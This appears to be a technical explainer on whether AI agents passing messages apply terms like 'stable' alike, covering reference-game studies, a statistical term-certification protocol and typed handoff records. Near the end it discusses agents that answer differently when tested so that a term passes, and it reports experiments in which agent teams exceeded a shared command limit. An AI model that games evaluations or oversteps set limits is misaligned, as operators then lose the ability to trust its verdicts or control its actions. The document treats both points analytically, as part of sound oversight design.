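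In a second experiment, Jones and colleagues tested whether style alone explained the problem. They told GPT-5 to use comparisons, keep its descriptions very short and shorten them further as the game went on. Messages in its games with people were then of human length, and accuracy improved slightly, but these pairs still chose correctly less often than human pairs and repeated less of their wording. Copies of GPT-5 that played each other with the same prompt were brief and accurate, although those games were run to develop the prompt, not as a planned test. Jones and colleagues suggest that partners need similar ways of interpreting the figures before they can build on each other's descriptions. On that view, an agent that works well with copies of itself may still do badly with a different partner.

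### Do the agents agree, or do they just write alike?

Two copies of a model might use the same words because they have worked together, or because each would have used those words anyway. *When conceptual pacts are broken*, a paper on human conversation, raises a similar question about whether people repeat an expression because they associate it with an object or because they have a pact with their partner to see the object that way.

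Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, used artificial pairs to separate the two explanations. They ran a tangram game with 45 pairs of GPT-5 copies and took transcripts of 42 human pairs from an existing collection. They then made artificial pairs by matching a round from one real pair with a round from another that concerned the same figure at a similar point in the game, so the two players had never played with each other. If shared words come from a shared history, the artificial pairs should have fewer of them.

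Among people, the odds that a turn contained a shared expression were nearly seven times higher in real pairs than in artificial ones. With GPT-5, the share of turns containing at least one shared expression was 0.979 in real pairs and 0.982 in artificial pairs, a negligible difference.

But this measure can hardly detect a difference. GPT-5's turns averaged about 59 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with about 7 for people, and a turn that long almost always contains something the partner also wrote. When Wang and colleagues instead tracked how much shared wording the pairs produced over time, real pairs of GPT-5 copies produced modestly more than artificial ones in the middle rounds. So a shared history seems to have influenced GPT-5's wording a little, though far less than it influenced people's.

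The GPT-5 pairs succeeded in 95% of rounds, but their errors were concentrated late in the game. Each increase of one standard deviation in the round number roughly tripled the odds of failure. Wang and colleagues see this as a failure to benefit from accumulated history, since later rounds draw on it most. Other possible causes are that later rounds gave the model more text and images to track, and that they came from fewer pairs, because a session ended as soon as a speaker revealed a figure's hidden label.

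Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) also reached a negative result in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*. They ran 89 pairs through four rounds of matching pictures of objects with no obvious names. The pairs covered every arrangement of people and models that take both images and text. According to Jones and colleagues, who describe the objects as baskets, the AI pairs formed no conventions and became less accurate from round to round. *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication* (2026) reports that Hua and Artzi (2024) also tested five such models over six rounds and found that, without prompting, the models did not shorten their descriptions or adapt to their partners.

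### Whether the results conflict

The findings of Jones and colleagues and of Wang and colleagues can both be true because the two studies measured different things. Jones and colleagues tested whether pairs got better at the game and more consistent in their wording, while Wang and colleagues tested whether shared words depended on having played together. Two copies of GPT-5 could have improved from 56% to 99% because each learned from the feedback which descriptions of a figure cause confusion, without the pair forming conventions of its own.

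The games also gave the agents different chances to learn. In Jones and colleagues' game, each figure came up five times and the agents had plenty of room for improvement. The GPT-5 pairs in the other game mentioned each figure only 1.72 times on average, and most of their choices were right from the start. Agents have little opportunity to form a pact when most figures come up once or twice and the first description already works.

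The conflict with Zeng and colleagues is harder to resolve, because both teams tracked accuracy over repeated rounds, and one saw it rise while the other saw it fall. Jones and colleagues point out that their partners swapped roles every round, whereas one partner did all the describing in Zeng and colleagues' game. An agent that swaps roles can reuse its partner's wording when its turn to describe comes. That may matter, but neither experiment isolates its effect, and the pictures and the number of rounds also differed.

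A more direct test would have two pairs of GPT-5 copies play until they were nearly perfect, then swap partners while keeping their memories. If accuracy fell, the agents had formed pacts; otherwise, they had learned to describe the figures in a way that any copy could follow. The artificial pairs can't be used to tell these outcomes apart, because they combine existing transcripts and nobody had to choose a figure in the combined versions. An operator whose agents all run on one model would prefer the second outcome, since the learning would carry over to new partners.

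### What these pairs had that a handoff lacks

Even the most encouraging result comes from conditions that a real system may not provide.

| | Pairs of GPT-5 copies in Jones and colleagues' game | The message about Substation 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Two copies with the same prompt | Possibly two models, with different instructions |
| History | 50 rounds with one partner | The current message, plus whatever the receiver has stored |
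| Feedback | Both learn the intended figure after every round | None until something goes wrong |
| Earlier meaning | The figures have no settled names | Each agent already has a firm reading of "stable" |

The last row may explain why GPT-5 learned so much faster than the receiver in the worked example. One pass through the figures with feedback raised its accuracy from 56% to 86%, but tangrams have no established names for new ones to displace. The receiver has to give up a reading of "stable" that has always made sense, and the tangram games don't show how much feedback that would take.

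There is especially little research on pairs of different models, and the closest experiment tested communication in only one direction. *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (Hua, Wang and Artzi, 2025) had several models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, describe everyday items such as a dustpan without naming them. GPT-4o mini picked an item after each description but never wrote descriptions itself. Each game had four items, and each item came up six times. Without extra training, none of the models tested formed conventions. Their messages often became longer during the game, and they used new words for items they had already described. These models are now old, and later ones may do better.

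No published study seems to have paired two different language models in a game where both describe and both choose. The closest evidence is from games between people and GPT-5, and it is discouraging because those pairs had history and feedback and still reached only about 70%. Two language models probably have more in common with each other than either has with a person, as their broad agreement over words such as "unlikely" suggests. Pairs of different models might therefore do better than people paired with GPT-5, but this is a guess.

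### Training models to form conventions

Developers can train models in the missing habit of shortening repeat mentions. Hua and colleagues searched 2,000 television scripts for places where a character mentions something at length and later refers to it more briefly. They fine-tuned Gemma and Llama models to prefer the long version for a first mention and the brief version for a repeat. They also trained the models to place a special marker before each repeat mention, to signal that the thing has come up before.

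In the word game, the trained Gemma shortened its messages by 26% between the first and last repetitions, from 42.1 characters to 31.0, and the trained Llama shortened its by 14%. Both also became more accurate. People's messages still ended up shorter, at 17.3 characters. Prompts alone did not work well on these models, but the humanlike prompt made GPT-5 brief.

In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a speaker model without using human conversations. They had it write four descriptions of a picture, had a listener model guess the picture from each, and trained the speaker to prefer the shortest description that led to a correct guess. In later games with human listeners, the speaker's messages about photographs became 41% shorter over the game, and its success rate rose by about 15%. Training for success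 alone made the messages 7% longer, while training for brevity alone produced short messages that listeners often misunderstood.

These experiments show that models can learn to adapt, but the training rewards brevity, which isn't what most operators need. A short name works because the partner remembers the long one. People who join a reference game late often can't follow the short names. An agent trained this way might drop "but not ready for full load" after a few successful exchanges with an engineering agent, and then send the same short message to a communications agent. Neither Vaduguru and colleagues nor Hua and colleagues tested what happens when somebody new reads the messages.

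### Groups that settle on a word, and agents outside them

Agents that interact often can reach agreement across a whole group, at least in simulation. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) and a larger follow-up, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026), both use a naming game. In each encounter, two agents drawn at random simultaneously choose a word from a fixed list. In the follow-up, they gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent then sees what its partner chose and remembers its last five encounters. The agents nearly always end up using the same word, even though nobody tells them to agree as a group.

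The word a group of agents settles on depends on the model they run on. Flint and colleagues simulated groups of 24 agents, with every agent in a group running on the same model. When the choice was between "her" and "his", groups based on Qwen and Phi models settled on "her", while groups based on GPT-4o and Llama settled on "his". Beforehand, single agents had shown almost no difference between the models.

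Group size also affects which convention agents adopt. For one pair of words, groups of three GPT-4o agents settled on the favoured word in 60% of runs, and groups of 100 did so in 98%. In one case, single Llama agents preferred one word but groups of six or more settled on the other. An operator who tests one agent therefore can't be sure which convention a group of its copies will adopt.

The words in these games don't refer to anything, so the games don't test whether agents who agree on a word would apply it to the same cases. A group could settle on "stable" as its preferred word and still disagree about whether it applies to the fragile substation. Flint and colleagues also tested only groups in which every agent ran on the same model, and they name mixed groups as a subject for future work.

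Still, the games show how separate groups can develop different habits. Suppose twenty grid agents exchange status messages all day and get quick feedback from the network. They may well come to use "stable" consistently, because any agent that uses it differently soon causes an error the others can see. A communications agent that receives one message a week takes no part in this process, and in the Bayesian account its expectations stay as they were after training. The grid agents' agreement can even make the problem worse, because no confusion within the group would prompt them to explain the word to outsiders.

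The outsider probably won't raise the question on its own. Wang and colleagues cite a finding by Shaikh and colleagues (2024) that language models tend to presume common ground (what both partners know and know they share) instead of building it step by step. Giving the outsider a transcript may not be enough. In *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication*, models followed a reference game between other partners. Even with the full dialogue, they did not consistently improve from round to round or reliably benefit from listening in from the start.

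For the short list of risky terms, rare messages between groups are therefore a greater concern than frequent messages within one. An operator can mark each handoff between groups and note whether the receiver ever learns what the sender meant. If it never does, even many messages without complaint are no evidence that the two agents read the term the same way.

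## Testing whether two agents apply a term alike

An operator with a short list of risky terms must find out which ones the agents read differently. Schoenegger and colleagues propose showing both agents the same cases, asking whether the term applies, and counting how often they contradict each other. A term passes if the results put a low enough upper bound on the true rate of contradiction, and the agents then use only terms that passed when making important decisions. The evidence for the procedure comes from simulations and one small laboratory test.

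### The idea behind the test

In 1960, Quine imagined a linguist learning an unknown language purely by observing its speakers. The linguist can say a sentence in different situations and see whether a speaker assents or dissents. Quine called the resulting pattern the sentence's stimulus meaning. According to Sacramento State's *QUINE*, its affirmative part is the set of stimulations that would prompt the speaker to assent.

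Quine had more trouble comparing two speakers. He first asked whether they would respond alike to the same sensory stimulation, but no two people have the same nerves, so it is unclear what would count as the same stimulation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine*, he eventually compared their responses to the same occasion instead. Schoenegger and colleagues compare agents in the same way.

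The encyclopedia also gives the example of a person who won't agree that "there's a rabbit" because they know the rabbit in front of them is fake, even though they use the word like everyone else. Similarly, a grid agent that has a record of a faulty transformer in its memory may deny that a substation is "stable", while a communications agent with no record of the fault says it is. To test only how the agents use the term, an operator should give both the same file on each case and switch off their other memory. Leaving the memory on tests the system as it actually runs, but the agents may then disagree because they have different information, not because they use the term differently.

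Other researchers compare how agents use or describe words, rather than their verdicts. *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (2026) compared the contexts in which AI agents on the social network Moltbook and people on Reddit used the same words. The agents closely reproduced the human contexts for terms from the philosophy of mind, even though those terms arguably don't apply to the agents, so this method can miss the same differences as comparing word vectors. *A Semiotics-Aware Framework for Evaluating Fidelity and Coverage in Natural Language Generation* (2026) compared models' descriptions of words with several senses and found little overlap, perhaps partly because the models described different valid senses. Two such models might still agree about every case that comes up in a particular job.

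### The procedure

1. **Collect events.** An event is anything both agents can examine, such as a post, a transaction or a record of a substation's condition. Each event has a fixed public identifier, so anyone can check that the agents judged the same thing.
2. **Ask both agents whether the term applies.** Each agent assents, dissents or gives a neutral verdict, which means that it is undecided.
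3. **Enter every verdict in a ledger.** Each entry gives the agent, event, term and verdict. Nobody should be able to alter old entries unnoticed, because outsiders need the ledger to recompute the result.
4. **Work out the contradiction rate.** Only events on which both agents commit themselves count as comparisons. The rate is the number of contradictions divided by the number of comparisons.
5. **Work out the coverage.** This is the number of comparisons divided by the number of events on which at least one agent commits itself. It has to reach a chosen floor.
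6. **Calculate an upper bound on the true contradiction rate.** If the bound is no higher than the chosen limit and the coverage is sufficient, the term passes.

Each certification covers one term and one pair of agents. Under a rule Schoenegger and colleagues call core-guarded reasoning, the agents may use only certified terms in decisions on which they must agree. They may still use other words for exploration and low-stakes messages. If "stable" failed certification, for example, the communications agent could not rely on that word to announce that power was back. It would need a certified term or the load figures.

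The table gives invented results for "stable" across 140 events.

| Verdicts | Events |
|---|---|
| Both agents say yes | 58 |
| Both agents say no | 40 |
| Grid agent says yes, communications agent says no | 2 |
| One agent commits itself, the other is neutral | 25 |
| Both agents are neutral | 15 |

Two of the 100 comparisons are contradictions, so the observed rate is 2%. At least one agent committed itself on 125 events, so coverage is 80%.

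The true rate could be higher than 2%, because another 100 events might have produced more contradictions. The Wilson upper bound allows for this:

*u = [p + z²/2k + z√(p(1−p)/k + z²/4k²)] / (1 + z²/k)*

Here *p* is the observed contradiction rate, *k* is the number of comparisons, and *z* depends on the confidence level and is 1.645 for a one-sided 95% bound. With two contradictions in 100 comparisons, the numerator is 0.0200 + 0.0135 + 0.0267 = 0.0602 and the denominator is 1.0271, so *u* is about 5.9%. "Stable" would pass a limit of 6% but fail a limit of 5%.

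The margin of error taught in introductory courses doesn't work here because it shrinks to zero when every answer is the same, as Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. Five comparisons without a contradiction would seem to prove that the contradiction rate is zero. The Wilson upper bound for the same five comparisons is 35%. When *k* comparisons produce no contradictions, the bound simplifies to *z²/(k + z²)*, and it takes 52 such comparisons to bring it below 5%.

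Schoenegger and colleagues suggest limits of 2% to 5% for safety-critical work and 10% to 20% for exploratory work. A strict limit takes many comparisons to meet, since even a term with no contradictions needs 133 to pass at 2%.

### Disagreements that the rate can hide

A case where one agent says yes and the other is undecided can do damage even though it doesn't count as a contradiction. If the execution agent flags only cases it is sure are "high-risk", an undecided verdict has the same effect as a no. The coverage floor limits how often this can happen, but Schoenegger and colleagues set it at only 10% in their simulations. At that level, a term could pass with 52 comparisons and no contradictions while one of the agents was undecided on another 468 events. For a word that triggers an action, the floor should be much higher.

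The contradiction rate also weights errors in both directions equally, although a sender normally writes a term only when it judges that the term applies. In the invented results, the grid agent called the substation "stable" in 60 of the comparisons, and the communications agent disagreed in two of those. The relevant rate for this handoff is therefore 2 in 60, with an upper bound of 9.6%.

An overall disagreement rate can be especially misleading for terms that rarely apply. Suppose a policy agent says that "escalate" applies to two cases out of 120, and an execution agent says it applies to none. The upper bound on their disagreement rate is 4.9%, so the term passes a 5% limit even though the execution agent missed both cases the policy agent wanted escalated. An operator can guard against this by including enough cases to which the sender (here, the policy agent) applies the term and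 calculating a separate bound for them.

### What the experiments found

Schoenegger and colleagues first simulated two agents with a vocabulary of six colour terms. Each run had 1,000 events, 400 for certification and 600 for measuring disagreement afterwards. The limit was 5% and the confidence level was 95%.

| Simulated agents | Contradictions, all terms | Contradictions, certified terms only | Average number of terms certified |
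|---|---|---|---|
| Identical apart from random noise | 2.1% | 2.1% | 3.8 of 6 |
| Moderately different | 7.4% | 2.1% | 2.6 of 6 |
| Randomly different | 40.7% | 1.8% | 0.2 of 6 |

The remaining 2% or so is roughly what the noise alone would produce. The simulation flipped 1% of the committed verdicts at random, and two identical agents with that error rate contradict each other about 2% of the time (2 × 0.01 × 0.99). For the moderately different agents, certification therefore removed almost all the disagreement caused by differences in meaning.

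It also removed many good terms. Identical agents lost more than two of their six terms on average, although they did not really disagree about any of them. Small samples make this likely. With 100 comparisons, a term whose true contradiction rate is 2% has only about a 40% chance of passing a 5% limit. A failed term may just need more test cases, and an operator can look at the contradictions in the ledger to see whether they have anything in common.

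When the agents used words at random, 95 of the 100 runs correctly certified no terms. Those runs left nothing to measure, so the 1.8% figure presumably comes from the other five. Calling this a 96% reduction in disagreement makes the result sound more useful than it is, because in most runs the agents had no vocabulary left for making a joint decision.

The laboratory test used the two content moderation models described earlier, both fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The researchers certified terms on 120 events and raised the limit to 6%. Only two of the six terms, "benign" and "sensitive", passed. On later events, the contradiction rate fell from 5.3% with all six terms to 2.6% with these two.

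"Harmful", "misleading", "spam" and "escalate" all failed the test, and these are the words that would normally lead a moderation system to act. The agents could still agree that a post was harmless, but they no longer had words for removing a post or sending it to a person. Contradictions fell because the agents stopped using the disputed words, and somebody would still have to decide which posts were harmful.

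The improvement rests on very little data. Schoenegger and colleagues measured it on 50 events, so two terms gave at most 100 comparisons, and a contradiction rate of 2.6% means one or two contradictions. Suppose there were two in 76 comparisons. If the two certified terms were no better than the full list, with a true rate of 5.3%, a result this low would still occur about 23% of the time.

The choice of limit also affected which terms passed. At 95% confidence, a term with two contradictions needs at least 118 comparisons to pass a 5% limit, and there were only 120 certification events. "Sensitive" had a contradiction rate of 2%, so it would probably have failed under the limit used in the simulations, leaving the moderators with only "benign".

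### How far the guarantee holds

Schoenegger and colleagues present the guarantee as a theorem that, at a 95% confidence level, the true contradiction rate of a certified term is within the limit with at least 95% probability. They say this follows directly from the coverage of the Wilson bound, but the Wilson bound is an approximation. If the true rate is exactly 5%, 52 comparisons will produce no contradictions 6.9% of the time (0.95⁵²), not the promised 5% or less.

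An exact bound, known as the Clopper–Pearson bound, avoids the approximation. The table compares the two for a limit of 5%.

| Contradictions found | Comparisons needed, Wilson | Chance that a term with a true rate of 5% does this well | Comparisons needed, exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52 | 6.9% | 59 |
| 1 | 87 | 6.4% | 93 |
| 2 | 118 | 6.2% | 124 |
| 3 | 147 | 6.1% | 153 |

The Wilson bound can also be too cautious. *Evaluating Alternative One-Sided Coverage Intervals for a Proportion* (Liu and Kott, 2009) tested one-sided bounds on samples of 30. For upper bounds on small rates, which is the case here, the Wilson method was mostly too cautious, but every method could be right less often just before the region where it is always right. An operator who uses the smallest sample that could pass will tend to land where the bound is less reliable. With a fixed sample of 100 comparisons, a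 term passes if it has at most one contradiction, and a term with a true contradiction rate of 5% passes only 3.7% of the time.

Statisticians disagree about which bound to prefer. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals for small tests of language models because they consider the exact interval too wide. But their simulations used two-sided intervals and spread the true scores evenly between 0 and 100%, whereas certification needs only an upper bound, at disagreement rates close to zero. Liu and Kott warn that a method can work well for two-sided intervals and badly for one-sided bounds, because errors at the two ends of an interval may cancel out. Since the exact bound needs only six or seven extra comparisons at a 5% limit, it is the better choice for terms that control serious decisions.

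The operator has to fix the number of comparisons in advance, whichever bound they use. Someone who checks the result after 52, 87 and 118 comparisons, and stops as soon as the term passes, will certify a term with a true disagreement rate of 5% about 12% of the time.

A more basic problem is that the 95% describes the procedure, not the terms that pass. As Bowyer and colleagues explain, a 95% confidence interval comes from a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples. The share of certified terms that exceed the limit also depends on which terms were tested. Suppose an operator tests 100 terms, 20 with a true contradiction rate of 1% and 80 with a rate of 6%. If the operator requires 52 comparisons without a contradiction, about 12 of the first group and three of the second will pass, so one certified term in five will exceed the 5% limit. *False discovery rate-adjusted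 multiple confidence intervals for selected parameters* (Benjamini, Yekutieli and colleagues, 2005) shows more generally that intervals lose their stated coverage when researchers report them only for results selected after seeing the data.

The risk also grows with the number of terms. If 20 terms all had true rates just over the limit, and each had a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one would pass is 64%. The simplest correction is to divide the permitted 5% error by the number of terms tested. For 20 terms, this raises the number of clean comparisons needed for each from 59 to 117. An operator testing only five or six terms needs far fewer extra comparisons, which is a good reason to keep the list short.

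Errors also add up within a decision. Schoenegger and colleagues promise agreement on "each individual certified term", but a single decision may depend on several. If it uses five terms, each with a 5% contradiction rate, the agents could contradict each other on at least one up to 25% of the time.

### Choosing the test cases

A contradiction rate applies only to the kinds of cases tested. Easy cases, such as the dead substation in the earlier table, reveal little, so a test also needs borderline ones.

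To find borderline cases, the operator can write down several reasonable boundaries for the term and collect the cases that fall inside some of these boundaries but outside others. This method borrows from supervaluationism, a theory of vagueness that treats a statement as definitely true only if it is true wherever one might reasonably draw the line. *A Factorized Probabilistic Model of the Semantics of Vague Temporal Adverbials* (2025) outlines the theory.

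Adding many borderline cases makes a test better at finding disagreement, but the test's overall rate no longer estimates how often the agents will disagree at work. Suppose that the grid and communications agents contradict each other on 20 of 50 borderline cases and on none of 100 typical ones. The combined rate is 13%, but the rate at work depends on how many messages are borderline. If 5% are borderline in an ordinary week and half are during a major outage, the expected contradiction rates are 2% and 20%. An average over the whole year would make the term look safe because major outages are rare, even though a misreading would do the most damage during one.

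It is therefore best to keep two sets of cases. The borderline set shows where the agents draw the line differently. A random sample of real cases, taken separately for normal operation and emergencies, gives the rates to use for certification. If an operator wants one figure from a weighted mixture, the Wilson formula needs adjusting. Liu and Kott describe a common method that replaces the number of comparisons with an "effective" sample size.

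Similar cases also provide less evidence than the same number of distinct ones. If an operator asks a language model to write 100 scenarios, it may produce only ten situations, repeated with different names. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this effect with mathematics problems. When a test consisted of 100 problems from 100 templates, scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points. With ten variants of each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, and 95% intervals contained the true score only about half the time.

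The standard correction divides the number of cases by *1 + (m − 1)ρ*, where *m* is the number of variants per template and *ρ* measures how similar their results are. Qiu found a *ρ* of about 0.74 for the mathematics problems. If scenarios for "stable" were equally similar and came in groups of five, 59 comparisons would be equivalent to only about 15 independent ones. Programming tasks from the same software project had a *ρ* of only about 0.04, so the loss can be much smaller. Nobody seems to have measured *ρ* for verdicts on terms, so the safest approach is to base each case on a different incident.

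An operator shouldn't expect perfect agreement, since even experts disagree about fine distinctions. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.600 between expert lexicographers assigning words to finely divided dictionary senses, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement between the best models and the experts was slightly lower, at 0.551. With broader senses, the models' agreement with the experts was not significantly different from the experts' agreement with each other. Kappa can't be converted directly into a contradiction rate, but the finding suggests that agents apply some terms differently because the categories are too fine. Two agents that can't agree on five levels of risk might still agree on whether a case needs review.

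### Phrases and contexts

A phrase such as "high-risk" needs its own test, even if "high" and "risk" have both passed. Quine tested whole sentences, such as "That is a rabbit", and sentences are often the better unit for handoffs too. "Substation 7 is stable", "stable for now" and "not yet stable" could each lead the communications agent to act differently. Nobody could test every combination, so it makes more sense to give agents a few fixed status phrases and certify those.

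Some terms also change meaning with context. Schoenegger and colleagues give the example of "sensitive", which may mean one thing in medicine and another in politics. They argue that this does no harm if both agents make the same distinction, because the test will then find agreement in both fields. If only one agent makes it, the term will correctly fail the test.

That reply works only if the test includes enough cases from each field. Schoenegger and colleagues say that the method suits situations where the sample covers the relevant contexts, and they leave certification by context to future work. Suppose the agents agree on all 80 political cases but contradict each other on two of 20 medical ones. The overall contradiction rate is 2%, which passes a 6% limit, but the rate in medicine is 10%. An operator should therefore treat "sensitive" in medicine and "sensitive" in politics as two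 terms, each with its own bound.

### More than two agents

The protocol compares two agents at a time. Schoenegger and colleagues expect the same logic to work for larger groups, though with more audits. Ten agents form 45 pairs. If all ten judge the same 59 events, an operator can compare every pair using their 590 verdicts, whereas testing each pair separately would require 5,310. The number of tests still grows with the group, and so does the chance that a bad term passes one of them.

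Any two agents that pass consequential messages to each other should have their own test, because agreement does not always carry over from one pair to the next. Suppose the grid agent and the repair agent contradict each other on at most 5% of events, and so do the repair agent and the communications agent. If all three decide on every event whether the term applies, the grid and communications agents will contradict each other on at most 10%, because whenever they do, the repair agent must contradict one of them. But the repair agent may be undecided on exactly the events that divide the other two. It could then contradict neither of them, even if they often contradicted each other.

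### Agents that answer differently when tested

The guarantee assumes that an agent's verdicts in the test reflect how it uses the term at work. Schoenegger and colleagues consider an agent that pretends to agree so that a term will pass, then exploits the difference. They argue that this is probably beyond current systems, because the agent would have to recognise the test, work out what its answers will affect, keep up the deception across many events and then switch back. They offer no experiment to support this, and their introduction lists agents that behave differently during evaluation as a possible source of diverging meanings. For more capable agents, they suggest testing at random times and keeping some test events in reserve.

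Even without intending to deceive, an agent can answer a question about a term differently from how it uses the term in its work. A question such as "Does 'stable' apply to this substation?" prompts a careful judgement, while an agent halfway through drafting an announcement may continue from the word without making that judgement. The way researchers put the question also mattered in the *VAQUUM* experiments, so this is a reasonable worry.

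An operator can reduce the difference by testing terms inside ordinary work. The grid agent receives a test case and writes its usual status message. The communications agent then drafts its usual announcement without sending it. If the record describes a fragile substation and the communications agent tells residents in its draft to use power normally, the operator has found a contradiction without asking either agent about the word. This takes longer than asking the agents for verdicts, so it best suits the one or two terms at the top of the short list.

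## Writing handoffs that carry their own definitions

If "stable" fails its test, the operator can have the grid agent report more of the underlying facts about the substation, so that less depends on how the receiver reads one word.

### One sentence in four versions

The table rewrites the message about Substation 7 in steps. The details are invented.

| Version | What the grid agent sends |
|---|---|
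| Free text | "Substation 7 is now stable." |
| Text with a definition | "Substation 7 is now stable: it is within technical limits and no longer risks a cascading failure, but it can't yet carry its full load." |
| Typed record | Separate fields for the load limit, its unit, the permitted actions and the time the record expires |
| Record with a versioned definition | The same fields, plus "definitions: grid-status 3.2" |

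Free text leaves the receiver to choose a reading, and even a more capable model can't reliably choose the right one. Heng (2026) proves a general version of this in *Global Coherence*, a preprint from the company Tote AI. A receiver can be certain of acting acceptably only if a single action is acceptable in every state of the world that fits what it has seen. If *k* states fit and no action is acceptable in more than one of them, the best guessing strategy succeeds one time in *k*.

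The theorem also suggests a fallback for when a message calls a substation "stable" but leaves out the load limit. An operator could make it the default to ask residents to keep their heating low. "Stable" can describe either a fragile substation or one carrying its full load, and this request is acceptable in both cases, though sometimes needlessly cautious. Telling residents to use power normally is acceptable only if the substation can take the full load.

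In one of Heng's experiments, a language model had to work out the current setting of a parameter that three teams had changed, reverted and reapplied. The model solved all 40 tasks when it could see the last event. Without it, the model solved 12 to 17, not significantly more than the one in three expected by chance, even with longer reasoning, separate reviewers or majority votes. Adding one sentence that stated the missing event brought the score back to 40. An ordinary sentence can therefore be enough, as long as it contains the fact the action depends on.

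The text with a definition contains such a fact, a warning that the substation can't carry its full load, so the communications agent should no longer announce that everything is fixed. But the text doesn't specify how much load is safe or for how long, and an agent in between might shorten the message and drop the warning. The sentence would also be hard for a program to check before the announcement goes out.

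A typed record puts each fact in its own field with a fixed type, such as a number or a time.

| Field | Value | Misreading it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Load limit | 40 | "Stable" means able to carry a full load |
| Unit | MW | 40 is a percentage of capacity |
| Survives one more fault | Yes | Supplying every customer means out of danger |
| Permitted actions | Supply essential services; ask residents to limit use | Any announcement is allowed once power is back |
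| Valid until | 18:00 UTC, 3 November 2026 | An old status still holds |

A good way to choose the fields is to test them against the five substation states used earlier to compare the agents' verdicts. Any two states that call for different actions must produce different records. A load limit distinguishes the fragile substation from a fully working one. The record also needs the field about faults, to distinguish the fully working one from a substation that supplies everybody but is one fault away from a cascading failure.

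Some misreadings are still possible. If the substation is already carrying 25 MW, "load limit: 40 MW" could allow 15 MW more, or 40 MW more for a total of 65 MW. "Essential services" might mean only hospitals, or it might include mobile phone masts. The communications agent could read "valid until 18:00" as the time normal supply resumes and tell residents so.

The fourth version deals with these by pointing to a definition file. Version 3.2 of the file could define the load limit as a total, list the essential services, and require receivers to treat the substation's state as unknown once a record expires. A receiver that has only version 3.1 should reject the record and fetch the newer file. This prevents the version mix-up possible in *The Semantic Training Gap*, but only if nobody edits a published version without giving it a new number.

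The two agents can still read the same definition differently, so important fields need the same test as important words. The sender can also fill in a field wrongly, so software should copy the load limit and the time directly from the monitoring system where possible. Every field should also allow "unknown", because a model that has to enter a number may make up a plausible one.

### Stating a limit and enforcing it

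A field of permitted actions lists what the receiver may do but doesn't stop it from doing anything else. Heng tested this with a team of three agents that shared a limit of 20 commands. The team exceeded the limit in all five runs. When the agents could see a live count of the commands used, they still exceeded it in four of five. When the software around the agents kept the count and blocked the 21st command, no run went over. Five runs per condition is a small sample, but the pattern is a good reason to put the check in the tool that publishes announcements, which could block a notice about normal use unless the current record permits one.

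The check should happen at the moment of action, because the substation may change before the record expires. Heng also ran customer service tasks in which something quietly undid a change the agent had made. Agents whose software detected this and notified them scored 1.00 on the benchmark's own grading. Agents whose software checked only when they called a tool scored 0.07, because they had no reason to return to a finished job.

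Heng, the sole author, works for the company named on the preprint and promises to release the studies' code and run records. The experiments also concern missing facts, shared budgets and undone changes, so they support the record's design but don't measure how often agents misread a term.

### The loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter

A written definition does little good if the sender's software doesn't follow it. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter this way in 1999. The case involved two teams and their software rather than AI agents, but it is unusually well documented. The *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) traces the loss to a file passed from one team's software to the other's.

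The orbiter used flywheels to control which way it pointed, and it regularly fired small thrusters to take momentum out of them. Each firing also nudged the spacecraft off course. Ground software recorded the impulse of each firing (force multiplied by time) in a file, and navigators at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used the file to calculate the orbiter's path. The specification for the file required newton-seconds. The software wrote the values in pound-seconds, and one pound-second is about 4.45 newton-seconds. A firing of 1 pound-second therefore went into the file as 1, and the navigation software treated it as 1 newton-second, less than a quarter of the true impulse.

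For the first four months of the flight, the navigators couldn't use the files because of format errors and wrong data about the spacecraft's orientation. Engineers had noticed and fixed these faults by April 1999, but the numbers were still in the wrong unit. Within a week, it was apparent that the files understated the effect of the thruster firings. The cause was hard to find because most of the thrust was at right angles to the line of sight from Earth, where the navigators' measurements couldn't detect it. The team also discussed the discrepancies by email instead of filing them in the project's problem-reporting system.

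The orbiter was meant to pass 226 km above Mars on its first approach. Investigators later estimated that it had come within 57 km, and it was thought unable to survive below 80 km.

A unit field alone might not have saved the orbiter. If the software had labeled pound-second values "newton-seconds," the file would have looked even more trustworthy. Only a comparison with something outside the file could have revealed the error. NASA's investigators found that the ground software did not appear to have been tested end to end. They also found that the spacecraft had been sending Earth its own, correct calculations of its velocity changes, but the navigators didn't know this until long after launch. Comparing those figures with the tracking data early on might have exposed the problem.

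The equivalent check for Substation 7 would compare the load limit in the record with the protection settings at the substation, at least once before the system goes live and again after any change to the software that fills in the field.

### What agent protocols fix and what they leave open

Two open standards already specify much of a handoff's format. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools such as databases, and Agent2Agent (A2A) lets one agent delegate work to another, possibly at a different company. The final text of A2A version 1.0 dates from March 2026, according to the developer guide *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026). MCP's latest release came out in July 2026 (Anthropic, *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude*, 2026).

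An A2A agent publishes a card that describes what it can do and how to reach it. Agents then organize work into tasks, each with an identifier and a state, and exchange messages about them. A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* assumes that agents have no access to one another's memory, tools or internal state. The communications agent therefore can't look up how the grid agent uses "stable". It has only the message and the card, whose skill descriptions are free text.

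An A2A message can contain text, files or structured data. According to Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a technical reference for A2A, structured data can be any value in JSON, a common text format for records. All four versions of the substation message are therefore valid A2A messages.

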